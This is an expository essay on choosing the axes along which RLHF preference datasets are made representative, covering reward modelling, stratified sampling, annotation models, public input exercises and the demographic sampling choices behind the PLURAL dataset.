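# Choosing the axes along which preference datasets are made representative

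## What a preference dataset samples and what "representative" can mean

A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate responses to each prompt, and records of which response a person preferred. Developers of AI assistants use these datasets to teach a language model which of its possible answers people prefer. The people who make the choices, called annotators, may be hired workers or experts, survey participants, or users who click on the answer they like better.

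People, their prompts, and a model's possible responses vary in more ways than any dataset can cover. Dataset builders therefore deliberately vary the data along a few chosen axes, such as the annotators' age, the language of the prompts, or how far the responses defer to the user. Survey statisticians have faced the same choice since the 1890s. Most of the vocabulary comes from them, including the word "representative", which has been a source of problems for about as long.

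### From a choice to a reward

Developers collect preferences mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they use preferences because nobody can write down a precise function for how good an answer is, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

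An annotator usually enters a prompt, reads two responses and marks which is better, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-step scale with no middle option, so annotators could not mark a tie. But the developers trained the reward model only on which response was preferred, so slight and strong preferences counted equally. As Lambert points out, the preferred response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

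A reward model turns these choices into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which predicts how much people would prefer that response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

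Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that an annotator picks A. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response to the same prompt changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

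Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so whatever is missing from the pairs is also missing from what the assistant learns.

The formula has no term for who made the choice. If 70 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B, training pushes the reward difference toward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether the other 30 percent are scattered at random or belong to one community whose members nearly always prefer B. With a different mix of annotators, the same two responses would get different scores.

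### Prompts, responses and labels

A preference dataset is really three samples, one inside another. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which presents a method for describing what such datasets encode, write the probability of a single record as a product:

Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p)

Here p is the prompt, A and B are the candidate responses, and y is the label, which records the winner. The factors in the product appear in the order the data is created. Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models generate responses to it, and an annotator chooses between them.

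Each of the three distributions can be lopsided while the other two are fine, so each has its own family of axes. The distribution of prompts calls for axes that describe situations, such as the topic, the language, or how much hangs on the answer. For the responses the axes describe behaviours: whether the model refuses, hedges, flatters, or takes a side. The labels depend on people, although the product above leaves them out of sight. Splitting the annotators into groups brings them back in:

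Pr(y | A, B, p) = sum over groups g of [share of labels from g] × Pr(y | A, B, p, g)

Recruitment determines each group's share of the data, but not how the group chooses or whether its choices mean anything. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often reflect no real preference, a problem that a better mix of people wouldn't fix. The families also affect one another. Annotators often write their own prompts, so recruiting more farmers or nurses changes the situations in the data as well as the people.

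Behaviours are the easiest family to overlook, because generating responses, unlike recruiting people, looks like a technical matter. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the features on which the two responses in a pair differ. Their example is the emphasis on secular or traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both traditional, the dataset cannot be used to learn which emphasis anyone prefers, even if the people labelling it are a perfect cross-section of humanity.

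How often each response is sampled also matters. Chen and colleagues examined identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley-Terry. If the starting model favours no response, the method ranks each one by its average chance of beating the responses the developer sampled. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. If all three are sampled equally often, and a response counts as 50 percent against itself, A averages 53 percent and B averages 63, so B ranks first even though A beats it. If B makes up nine tenths of the sample and A and C share the rest, A ranks first, with 55 percent to B's 52. More generally, for some sets of consistent preferences, the choice of sampling can put the best response in any position except last. Sampling does not change the order when people's choices obey Bradley-Terry, but Chen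 and colleagues call that assumption "stringent", and real annotators may not satisfy it.

### Stratified sampling

Suppose a developer picks 200 annotators by simple random sampling, which gives everyone the same chance of selection, from a population in which 2 percent belong to some minority. The sample will contain 200 × 0.02 = 4 minority members on average, but about one sample in eleven will contain only one or none.

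Stratified sampling fixes the number of people drawn from each group instead of leaving it to chance. As Zhao (2020) describes it in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, the sampler divides the population into non-overlapping strata that together include everyone, draws a separate sample from each, and then weights the results by the strata's relative sizes. In the example, the developer could fix the minority's number at 4, its proportional share, or at 40, which is enough to see some variety within the group. With 40, each minority member gets a weight of 0.1 and everybody else a weight of 1.225, so the minority's share of the weighted total is again 2 percent. Allocation, which is deciding how many places each stratum gets, is separate from the choice of strata.

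The same arithmetic applies to prompts and responses. If 2 percent of users' questions concern medication, 200 randomly drawn prompts will contain about four such questions.

Neyman (1934), which established stratified random sampling for a wide audience, compared two older practices, random selection and purposive selection. In purposive selection, the sampler picks units so that the sample resembles the population on known characteristics. Stratification combines the two practices by using existing knowledge about group differences in a random draw, which makes the estimates more precise (Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*). However, the sampler can stratify only on differences that someone has already thought of and recorded.

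### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling" in 1979 and 1980. According to *The William Kruskal Legacy* (Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur, 2007), the papers trace how probability sampling grew out of a poorly defined notion of representativeness. Kruskal and Mosteller collected uses of the word "representative" from newspapers, science and statistics, and found nine meanings, according to *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009).

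Some of these meanings are of little use to anyone building a dataset. One is praise, where "representative" means only that the speaker thinks well of the data. The word is still used this way. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) found a 2021 dataset of time-related questions whose documentation called it representative of all possible information of that sort because it came from large Wikipedia passages. Another meaning is "typical". In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which they chose to be "as representative as possible" of American life. Chasalow and Levy recount that the Lynds also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left Muncie's Black residents out of the results.

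Three other meanings do real work for preference data.

A representative sample can mean **a miniature of the population**, with the same proportions. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær brought this idea to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. *A prediction approach to representative sampling* (Thomsen and Zhang, 2023) describes one of his surveys. He selected 128 counties and 23 towns, then men aged 17, 22, 27 and so on, then those whose names began with one of six letters, and checked the outcome against tables from the 1890 census. Most of his audience disliked the idea. One critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts".

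A sample can be called representative when it **covers the population's variety**. Every group that matters then has enough members in the sample, whatever its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this to Noah's Ark, which carried a pair of each animal regardless of how common it was.

"Representative" can mean **free of selection bias**, so that nothing about a person, prompt or response makes its inclusion more likely than the design intended. This depends on how the sample was drawn, so you can't verify it by inspecting the finished sample. Neyman applied the term to the sampling method itself, calling a method representative if the intervals it produces miss the true value no more often than a limit fixed in advance, whatever the population looks like.

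A dataset can have one of these properties and lack another. Zhao notes that Kiær himself wanted both a fair procedure and a miniature, and that a fair procedure can produce a poor miniature by bad luck. Miniature and coverage conflict more directly, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, choosing between them can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose a majority of 80 percent prefers response A to response B 75 percent of the time, while a minority of 20 percent prefers it 10 percent of the time. In a miniature, A wins 62 percent of the comparisons, and its reward is higher by about 0.49. If the developer recruits equal numbers from both groups and applies no weights, A wins 42.5 percent, and B's reward is higher by 0.30. Neither sample is mistaken. The miniature estimates what a randomly chosen person would pick, and the equal split gives each group the same influence, so the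 developer has to decide which of the two the reward should express. Calling the dataset "representative" doesn't settle this, because people use the word for both proportional and equal representation, and Chasalow and Levy conclude that it can "rarely stand alone".

It is safest to call a dataset representative only on named axes, and only if its proportions on those axes match those of a stated target population. This usage keeps the term separate from "coverage".

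### Matched on age and sex, skewed on religion

No sample can be a miniature of its population in every respect. In a 1977 passage reprinted in *Probability Samples, Convenience Samples, and the Future of Survey Research* (Langer, 2010), Gilbert, Light and Mosteller calculated that four marital statuses, two sexes, five family sizes, four regions, six types of city, five occupational groups, four levels of education and three of income make 57,600 combinations, and that one person in each would hardly be enough. Filling these combinations, which a dataset builder would call cells, would use up any plausible budget, even though the eight ordinary axes leave out others such as religion.

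A sample can match a population on the axes the sampler chose and still differ greatly on one the sampler left out. Suppose that half of a country's adults are women and half of each sex is under 45. Among the younger adults 20 percent attend a religious service every week, and among the older adults 60 percent do, with no difference between men and women, so the national figure is 40 percent. A developer recruits 400 annotators from an online work platform, 100 from each of the four combinations of age and sex, so the sample matches the country exactly on those two axes, even in combination. But the platform attracts secular people, and only 5 percent of its younger members and 15 percent of its older members attend weekly. The 400 annotators therefore include 40 weekly attenders, where a miniature of the country would have 160.

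Balancing on age helped a little. If 80 percent of the platform's members are under 45, a random draw from the platform would have contained only 7 percent attenders, and the age quota raised that to 10 percent. The quota corrected the part of the skew that came from age, but people who join the platform are also less likely to be attenders than others their age, and no quota on age or sex can correct that.

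Schouten and colleagues formalize this with two definitions. Under the strong definition, survey respondents are representative if everyone has the same probability of responding, independently of everyone else. Nobody can test this, because each person responds or fails to respond only once. Under the weak definition, which is testable, respondents are representative with respect to a variable X, such as age group, if the average response probability is the same in every category of X. Respondents who are representative with respect to age may not be representative with respect to religion.

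More data does not always make a sample more representative. Schouten and colleagues studied a 1998 Dutch household survey for which official registers supplied the true figures. In the full sample, 15.0 percent of people had a parent born abroad. After one month of interviews, 47.2 percent of the sample had responded, and the share among respondents was 12.9 percent. A second month raised the response rate to 59.7 percent but lowered the share to 12.5 percent, because it brought in more of the people who were already over-represented.

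Annotator pools are usually in a weaker position than that survey, which at least began with a proper sample, because people who sign up for online work select themselves. Langer reports a 2009 comparison by Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues in which two surveys with random samples missed known benchmarks by an average of 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points before weighting, while seven surveys of online volunteers missed by between 4.9 and 9.9. These are old figures about opinion polls and do not translate into reward model errors, but they suggest that unmeasured skew like that in the invented country is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) borrows its advice on selecting annotators for language models from survey practice. It recommends defining the target population, recruiting with stratified quotas, and using several channels to reach under-represented groups. In the invented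 country, using several channels is the step that would bring in the missing churchgoers.

Developers can also correct a sample after collecting it by weighting it, which survey statisticians call post-stratification. This also works only on axes that someone has named, and those axes are not always chosen systematically. Zhao compares three national surveys of mental health. The American survey adjusted for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and how urban the area was. The German one adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, and the Australian one did not adjust. The two that adjusted gave very little reasoning for their choice of characteristics.

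## Deciding what the dataset should represent, and who decides

Quotas and weights require a target population. The Dutch household survey had an obvious one, people living in Dutch households, but an AI assistant does not. Its developer might try to represent the people who use it, the citizens of the countries where it operates, or everyone its answers affect, and might care more about some questions than others. The developer has to decide this before choosing any axes, and any choice is a value judgment.

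### Four ways to count

Weighting by usage gives every prompt the same weight, so the people who write the most prompts have the most influence. The argument for it is that an assistant should serve the people who rely on it. If the developer weights by person instead, they have to decide whether to count all citizens or only users. People who have never used a chatbot can't say much about which of two answers is more useful, but they may have firm views on what a chatbot should tell their children.

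A survey by Anthropic (2026), the first in a series called the Anthropic Public Record, suggests how far AI users and the public can differ. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. About 6 percent used AI every day both at work and in their private lives, and this group skewed young, male, urban and college-educated. AI taking jobs worried 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day, 70 percent of those who did not use AI at all, and 64 percent of the public. A sample of daily workplace users would therefore give a figure near 54 percent, however large it was. However, the survey measured opinions about AI rather than choices between responses, and on some questions users and the public differed little. Of the people who used AI daily in both settings, 74 percent wanted the government involved in AI,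 compared with 71 percent of the public.

Weighting by stakes gives rare, dangerous cases a larger share of the dataset than weighting by frequency would. Suppose again that 2 percent of users' questions concern medication, that bad answers are equally common on every topic, and that a bad answer about medication does fifty times as much harm as any other. Medication then accounts for (0.02 × 50) / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98), or about half, of all the harm, and a developer could reasonably spend half the prompts on it. If the multiplier is ten, the share falls to 17 percent. Usage logs don't contain the multiplier, so someone has to judge how much worse a bad answer about medication is than a bad answer about something else.

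An assistant's answers can also affect people who don't use it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's dataset of value-laden prompts, includes one from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The applicants this manager would turn away may never use the assistant. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) adopts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's position that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. That standard is hard for a dataset to meet, because a random sample would need a list of everyone an assistant affects, and no such list exists. In practice, the developer would have to name the kinds of people the answers could hurt and recruit some of each.

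A developer can combine these options, for instance by counting citizens equally when recruiting annotators and weighting by stakes when choosing prompts.

### What the annotators are there to do

The right population to represent depends on why the developer is consulting annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons: extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely say which one they have in mind, even though each calls for different annotators, instructions and ways of handling disagreement.

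Under **extension**, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. Annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule answers they think are wrong. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators.

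When a dataset is meant to carry the designers' judgment into cases they haven't seen, demographic axes serve no purpose. Coyne notes that one would even expect a pool selected for this purpose to resemble the designers. The useful axes describe prompts and responses, and the budget should go to cases where annotators are likely to misread the instructions. Designers can treat disagreement as noise, check it against their own "gold standard" answers, and keep only the majority label.

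If annotators' judgments are treated as **evidence**, annotators know something that the designers don't, and designers who ignore them are being irrational. When the subject is a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, expertise is the axis that matters. Disagreement then means that somebody is wrong, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports going with the majority. If each of eleven annotators is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right just 25 percent of the time, so adding people who share a misconception makes the label worse.

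Coyne makes an exception for facts about harm, because often only people in a particular social position can anticipate how a decision will hurt them. To learn these facts, the developer needs a dataset that includes people from each relevant position, rather than one that mirrors the population's proportions.

Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community believes, for example whether it finds a song lyric offensive. Here demographic representation matters for the same reason as in an opinion poll, and the axes should be those on which opinion divides. A 60 to 40 split among annotators is then the finding. Coyne recommends passing the percentage to the reward model instead of just the majority answer, and he advises against scoring annotators on their agreement with one another.

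Under **authority**, the annotators decide. Their decision gives designers a reason to act even if it doesn't convince them, whereas evidence gives designers a reason to believe something about a response, such as that it is harmful. A lone annotator doesn't have this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it, like a "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

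Representation is essential in this model because the annotators are unelected and have no other claim to decide for everyone else. The axes have to include the divisions on which people would feel shut out if their side were missing. Disagreement is ordinary politics that calls for a fair rule. Majority rule is the usual starting point, though Coyne leaves room for giving small minorities more influence than their numbers would give them.

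The authority model's weak point is that it needs the developer's consent, which Coyne admits is seldom explicit. Without that consent, even a demographically perfect panel only offers opinions that the developer is free to ignore. One of Coyne's own examples shows how control can stay with the developer. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, models each annotator separately, so whoever runs the system can choose which groups sit on the jury that decides a case, and in what proportions.

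Coyne considers authority and extension incompatible. A developer who recruits a representative panel and then drops members for disagreeing with the researchers removes the independence that gave the panel its authority. If the developer also tells the public that the panel decided, Coyne sees a risk of "responsibility laundering", in which blame appears to pass to the annotators while the developer keeps control.

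### A vaccine question under each model

Suppose a parent asks whether a child who missed the measles vaccine can still catch up, and whether schools should be allowed to turn away unvaccinated children. Response A correctly says that the child can catch up, and argues that schools should have this power. Response B gives the same medical answer but sets out both sides of the school question. Response C also sets out both sides, but wrongly says that it is too late to vaccinate. Of 100 annotators who compare A with B, 60 prefer B.

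Under extension, the designers consult their policy. If the assistant is supposed to stay out of the argument about schools, B is correct, and the other 40 annotators need clearer instructions. If the policy is to side with public health agencies, the 60 who chose B were wrong, even though they were the majority. The designers need more prompts that mix medicine with politics, since the instructions are evidently unclear about such cases, but they don't need to know anyone's age or party.

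If preferences are treated as evidence, the developer first has to decide what they are evidence of. For questions about the medicine, the right annotators are paediatricians and pharmacists, who would reject C at once. Their training gives them no special insight into whether A or B is better, because both are medically sound. To learn which of the two the community prefers, the developer needs annotators who match the community on axes such as parenthood, religion and politics, and would record that 60 percent favour the balanced answer.

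Under authority, the developer might recruit the same miniature but would instead ask what the assistant should be allowed to say. A majority for B settles the matter even if the company prefers A. Who belongs to the population also matters more. Some children can't have the vaccine for medical reasons, so the school rule affects them directly, even if no one in their family uses the assistant.

Coyne would use more than one model for a prompt, assigning medication dosage to evidence and political controversy to authority. He also recommends annotating each quality of a response separately. A single overall label is a problem in the vaccine example because, when an annotator prefers C to A, we can't tell from the dataset whether she valued the balance or missed the medical error. The reward model may then learn to favour balanced answers that are false.

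Separate annotation costs more and still requires someone to decide what counts as medicine and what counts as politics. People who distrust vaccines will draw that line differently from paediatricians. Someone also has to decide how much a medical error counts against a lapse in balance. Coyne acknowledges that this weighting needs its own model, so the choice between extension, evidence and authority has to be made again for that model.

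Designers usually decide what the dataset should represent, and there are arguments for letting them. Coyne points out that extension keeps responsibility with an identifiable company, and that companies have a legitimate interest in things like their product's tone. The case is weaker on contested public questions. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts were trusted by 43 percent and the federal government by 20 percent, so the survey supports relying on expert evidence at least as much as on public authority.

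### Is real traffic a neutral sample?

A developer might hope to avoid these judgments by sampling in proportion to real traffic, so that the dataset reflects how people use the model and nobody at the company chooses which groups or topics to favour.

But a sample can be drawn in proportion to prompts or to users, and the results can differ widely. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 60 send fifty prompts a day and 940 send one. If the developer draws prompts at random, the 60 heavy users supply 3,000 of every 3,940, or 76 percent. If the developer draws users at random and takes one prompt from each, the heavy users supply 6 percent. Both samples come from the same log, and nothing in it determines which is right.

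The developer also partly shapes the traffic. Prices, supported languages and marketing all affect who uses the assistant, as does its past behaviour. If an earlier version refused most questions about medication, users will have learned to ask elsewhere, and a new dataset drawn from the log will contain few such questions. Weighting by traffic also counts a question about a recipe as much as one about an overdose, and gives no weight to people who don't use the assistant. Beltoft and colleagues make a similar point about the written principles that some developers train on. They argue that hiding who wrote such a document, and for whom, only "makes its partiality harder to identify and contest".

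Even if traffic sampling isn't neutral, there is a good case for it. Traffic shows where people will use the assistant, so a reward model that fits it well will make few errors per answer given. Traffic is also hard to manipulate, because an outside auditor with access to the log could check the proportions, whereas a stakes multiplier is a number that someone at the company made up and could adjust to get the dataset the company wanted. Heavy users may also hold views that will later become common. Anthropic says its 6 percent may be a preview of where mainstream opinion is heading, although it thinks their lower level of worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

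The argument about manipulation is serious, and it makes traffic a sensible default for everyday prompts, where mistakes do roughly the same harm whoever asks. But it doesn't justify using traffic when rare prompts account for much of the harm or when the people at risk aren't users. In those cases, a developer can keep most of the protection against manipulation by publishing the traffic proportions next to the ones used, with a reason for each difference.

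### Who has had a say in the axes

If the choice of axes is a value judgment, a developer can invite other people to make it. How much that achieves depends on what they are invited to decide. Beltoft and colleagues borrow a scale from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation. Its lowest level covers exercises that make decisions already made look participatory. The middle level covers consultations that nobody has to act on, and at the highest level citizens hold real power. Most public exercises AI companies have run so far fall in the middle, but they differ in whether participants could add something the organizers had not thought of.

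The 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went fairly far in letting the public propose axes. It used constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, instead of human annotators, compares responses against written principles. A principle might read "Choose the response that is most respectful", so anyone who proposes one is in effect proposing an axis for responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how 1,002 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organizers supplied 21 examples to start with, and 275 statements remained after they removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or off-topic proposals.

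To choose among these, the researchers first sorted participants into two opinion groups based on how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement with it. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, narrowly missing the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95 and 40 percent support would score 0.38. Because the groups came from the participants' votes, nobody had to decide beforehand whether age or party was the division that mattered.

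About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and the model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to opinion-poll questions matched those of American political groups less closely than the comparison model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. The representative panel had asked for impartiality, which makes a model's answers less representative of what people think.

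The participants influenced only the principles. The organizers recruited by age, gender, income and geography, and left out race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after a pilot without the filter produced poor data. They based the cut-off on the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Both models were trained on the same set of harmful prompts, so the public could add an axis for responses but not the prompts where it would matter. Huang and colleagues concede that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

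Another 2023 exercise came closer to asking the public about stakes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that the Collective Intelligence Project had around a thousand people rank AI risks and governance priorities for OpenAI, with concerns including overreliance and misuse. A ranking like this could guide how much of a dataset goes to each danger, although it doesn't supply the multipliers for weighting them.

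OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a larger effort to compare public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses per prompt. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated most of the responses to express different realistic opinions. Participants agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

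OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. The company did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they had meant. It also acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. In Coyne's terms, this process provides evidence about a community's views but leaves the decisions to the company.

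Participants had more freedom in one part of the study, which Hitzig and colleagues published as CoVal in January 2026. After ranking the responses to a prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could write and rate their own. They could therefore name a feature that OpenAI had missed, but only for prompts OpenAI had built around selected principles of its Model Spec, such as "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping".

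These added criteria were also at a disadvantage because no other participant saw them. The scoring rule for the full dataset multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 gets 10 points, and one that sixteen people rated +10 gets 20. The lone author's criterion still gets half as many points, but its score doesn't show whether the other fifteen people would have agreed. A condensed version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the condensed version omits both a criterion in favor of relevant Islamic context and one against moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it.

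Later exercises have mostly grown larger without giving participants more control over the axes. The nearly 52,000 Americans in Anthropic's survey picked their hopes for AI from a list of 17 and their fears from a list of 20, so they had less opportunity to raise new concerns than the 1,002 participants in the 2023 exercise. Interviews could restore some of that opportunity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a workshop summary, mentions a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people and could follow up on whatever they raised. Other attendees cautioned that the AI then decides what to ask and what to remember.

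The Collective Intelligence Project has moved toward testing models instead of training them. Agnew, its research director, says the organization consults people from over 70 countries every two months and uses their views as the standard for evaluating models. It has also announced a pilot in India with Microsoft Research India and Karya to test a community-driven way of evaluating models on social impact.

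Developers still largely write their main documents themselves. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models, other contributors and external reviewers. The California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document leaves Anthropic to decide, and that its thoroughness makes open questions look settled. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model on "beneficial traits" that it called a starting point, and said that the wider question of which values AI should embody needs collective input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that major AI companies have explored efforts to democratize alignment, but that these efforts don't seem to have been meaningfully adopted.

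Beltoft and colleagues propose a more lasting arrangement for publicly run national models, using Denmark as their example. Citizens would keep revising a constitution, and a deliberative body could mark a provision as contested and record the minority's wording beside the majority's. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement survived informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and belonged to a constituency rather than to scattered individuals. Dataset builders could use the same test to find axes along which to sample people, since a sample needs to capture lasting disagreements between groups over values.

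So far the proposal has run only as a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. Someone would have to choose those members, and Beltoft and colleagues accept that whoever designs the process makes value judgments before anyone has authorized them to.

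## Choosing axes for the people who give the preferences

After deciding whose preferences a dataset should represent, a developer has to choose which differences between those people to balance. The usual axes are country, values, expertise, and demographics such as sex and age. The developer can compare them by informativeness, practicality, and fairness. An axis is informative if it predicts which responses people prefer, and practical if the developer can measure it and find enough people in every stratum. Some axes are worth including even if they predict little, because leaving them out would be unfair.

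The tests often conflict. Political ideology predicts answers to political questions well, but a census doesn't record it, so any quota has to rest on opinion polls. Sex predicts few preferences, but it is easy to recruit by, and most people would object to an all-male panel. Evidence can show how well an axis predicts preferences and what it costs to recruit for, but not how much weight fairness should get against either.

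### How the PLURAL researchers chose sex, age and education

Many dataset builders use whatever axes their recruitment platform offers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) instead gives an explicit procedure for choosing them. The researchers started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries to questions such as how important family is and whether children should be obedient. Language models turned each selected person's answers into requests for advice, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that goes against them. The preferences in PLURAL are therefore inferred from survey answers, and nobody chose between the responses. Converting every respondent's answers would have been expensive, so the researchers sampled people from each country and had to decide what each sample should match.

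For each candidate demographic variable and each value question, they calculated R², the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between groups:

R² = [sum over groups of group's share × (group's mean − overall mean)²] / total variance

Suppose 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men agree with a statement, in a population with equal numbers of each. Each group's mean is 0.1 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so sex explains only 4 percent of it despite the twenty-point gap, and the other 96 percent is within the groups.

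Agarwal and colleagues weighed R² against the number of cells a variable would create and the number of people with missing data. They settled on sex, four age bands (15 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 or over) and three levels of education, which make 24 cells. This combination explained substantially more variation than sex and age alone, while finer combinations would have left cells sparse and excluded more people. They don't report the R² values, so readers can't tell how much education added or how the rejected variables compared.

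To set the sample size, they used total variation distance, which measures how far a sample's mix of people is from the population's:

TVD = ½ × sum over cells of |sample share − population share|

A distance of 0.05 means that a sample of 100 would match the population exactly if five of its members were replaced by people from other cells. For each country, the researchers simulated 10,000 stratified samples at each of a range of sizes from 50 to 500. The smallest size at which 99 percent of the samples stayed within 0.05 was between 50 and 100 in all 92 countries, so they used 100 people in each. Stratification makes such a small sample sufficient. If the 24 cells were equally large, a simple random sample of 100 would be off by about 0.19 on average, almost four times the limit.

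This test concerns only the mix of people. A sample of 100 still has a margin of error of about 10 points on an evenly divided question. Each cell holds about four people on average, which is too few to show what, for example, older women with little schooling prefer.

### What the R² criterion rules out

R² favours axes that divide the population into large groups. Suppose 2 percent of a population belongs to a religious minority, and 90 percent of its members agree with a statement, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Membership of the minority explains about 2 percent of the variation in agreement. Because the minority is so small, this 50-point gap explains no more than a 14-point gap between two halves of the population, with 57 percent of one half agreeing and 43 percent of the other. A developer worried about overlooking minorities should not rely on R² to find them.

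Ranking axes by their average R² also favours those that explain a little of the variation on every question over those that explain a lot on a few. If religion explained 20 percent of the variation on two questions out of forty and nothing on the rest, its average would be 1 percent. An axis that explained 2 percent on every question would rank higher, even if those two questions were the contentious ones. A developer can guard against this by looking at each axis's highest R² as well as its average.

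The choice of questions also affects which demographic variables look informative. Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 of the survey's 59 question groups, those about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about personal practices or the state of the world. Two coders who sorted the groups independently agreed on 79.7 percent of them, and a different line between values and practices could have changed the result.

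The procedure measures how well an axis predicts survey answers. Annotators also choose between responses based on length, tone, accuracy and layout, and their views on obedient children may be unrelated to those preferences. A developer with preference data from a pilot could run the same calculation on the annotators' actual choices.

### Recruiting by country

Country predicts people's values well. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from, using only their answers to the value questions. It was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, and 78.0 percent of the time when it used the synthetic preferences instead. However, the classifier could combine the answers to 41 groups of questions, so many small differences may have added up. The result doesn't mean that country is a good guide to what someone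 thinks about any one group of questions.

The researchers released data for only 20 of the 92 countries, so they could not treat all countries equally. Five of the 20 came from their evaluation. They drew the other 15 one at a time from the eight groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of the world's cultures, always choosing from the group with the fewest countries selected so far. Each group ended up with two or three countries.

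PLURAL covers a range of cultures but does not represent them in proportion to their populations. Iceland and India each contribute 100 people, although India has more than three thousand times as many inhabitants. There are also gaps within the cultural groups. The "African-Islamic" group consists of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, so PLURAL contains no Arab country. Someone who grouped the countries differently would have noticed a different gap.

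Recruiting live annotators by country is much harder than sampling from a finished survey. One of the most ambitious attempts is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through the online platform Prolific in late 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They described their backgrounds and values, then held conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The dataset contains 8,011 of these conversations.

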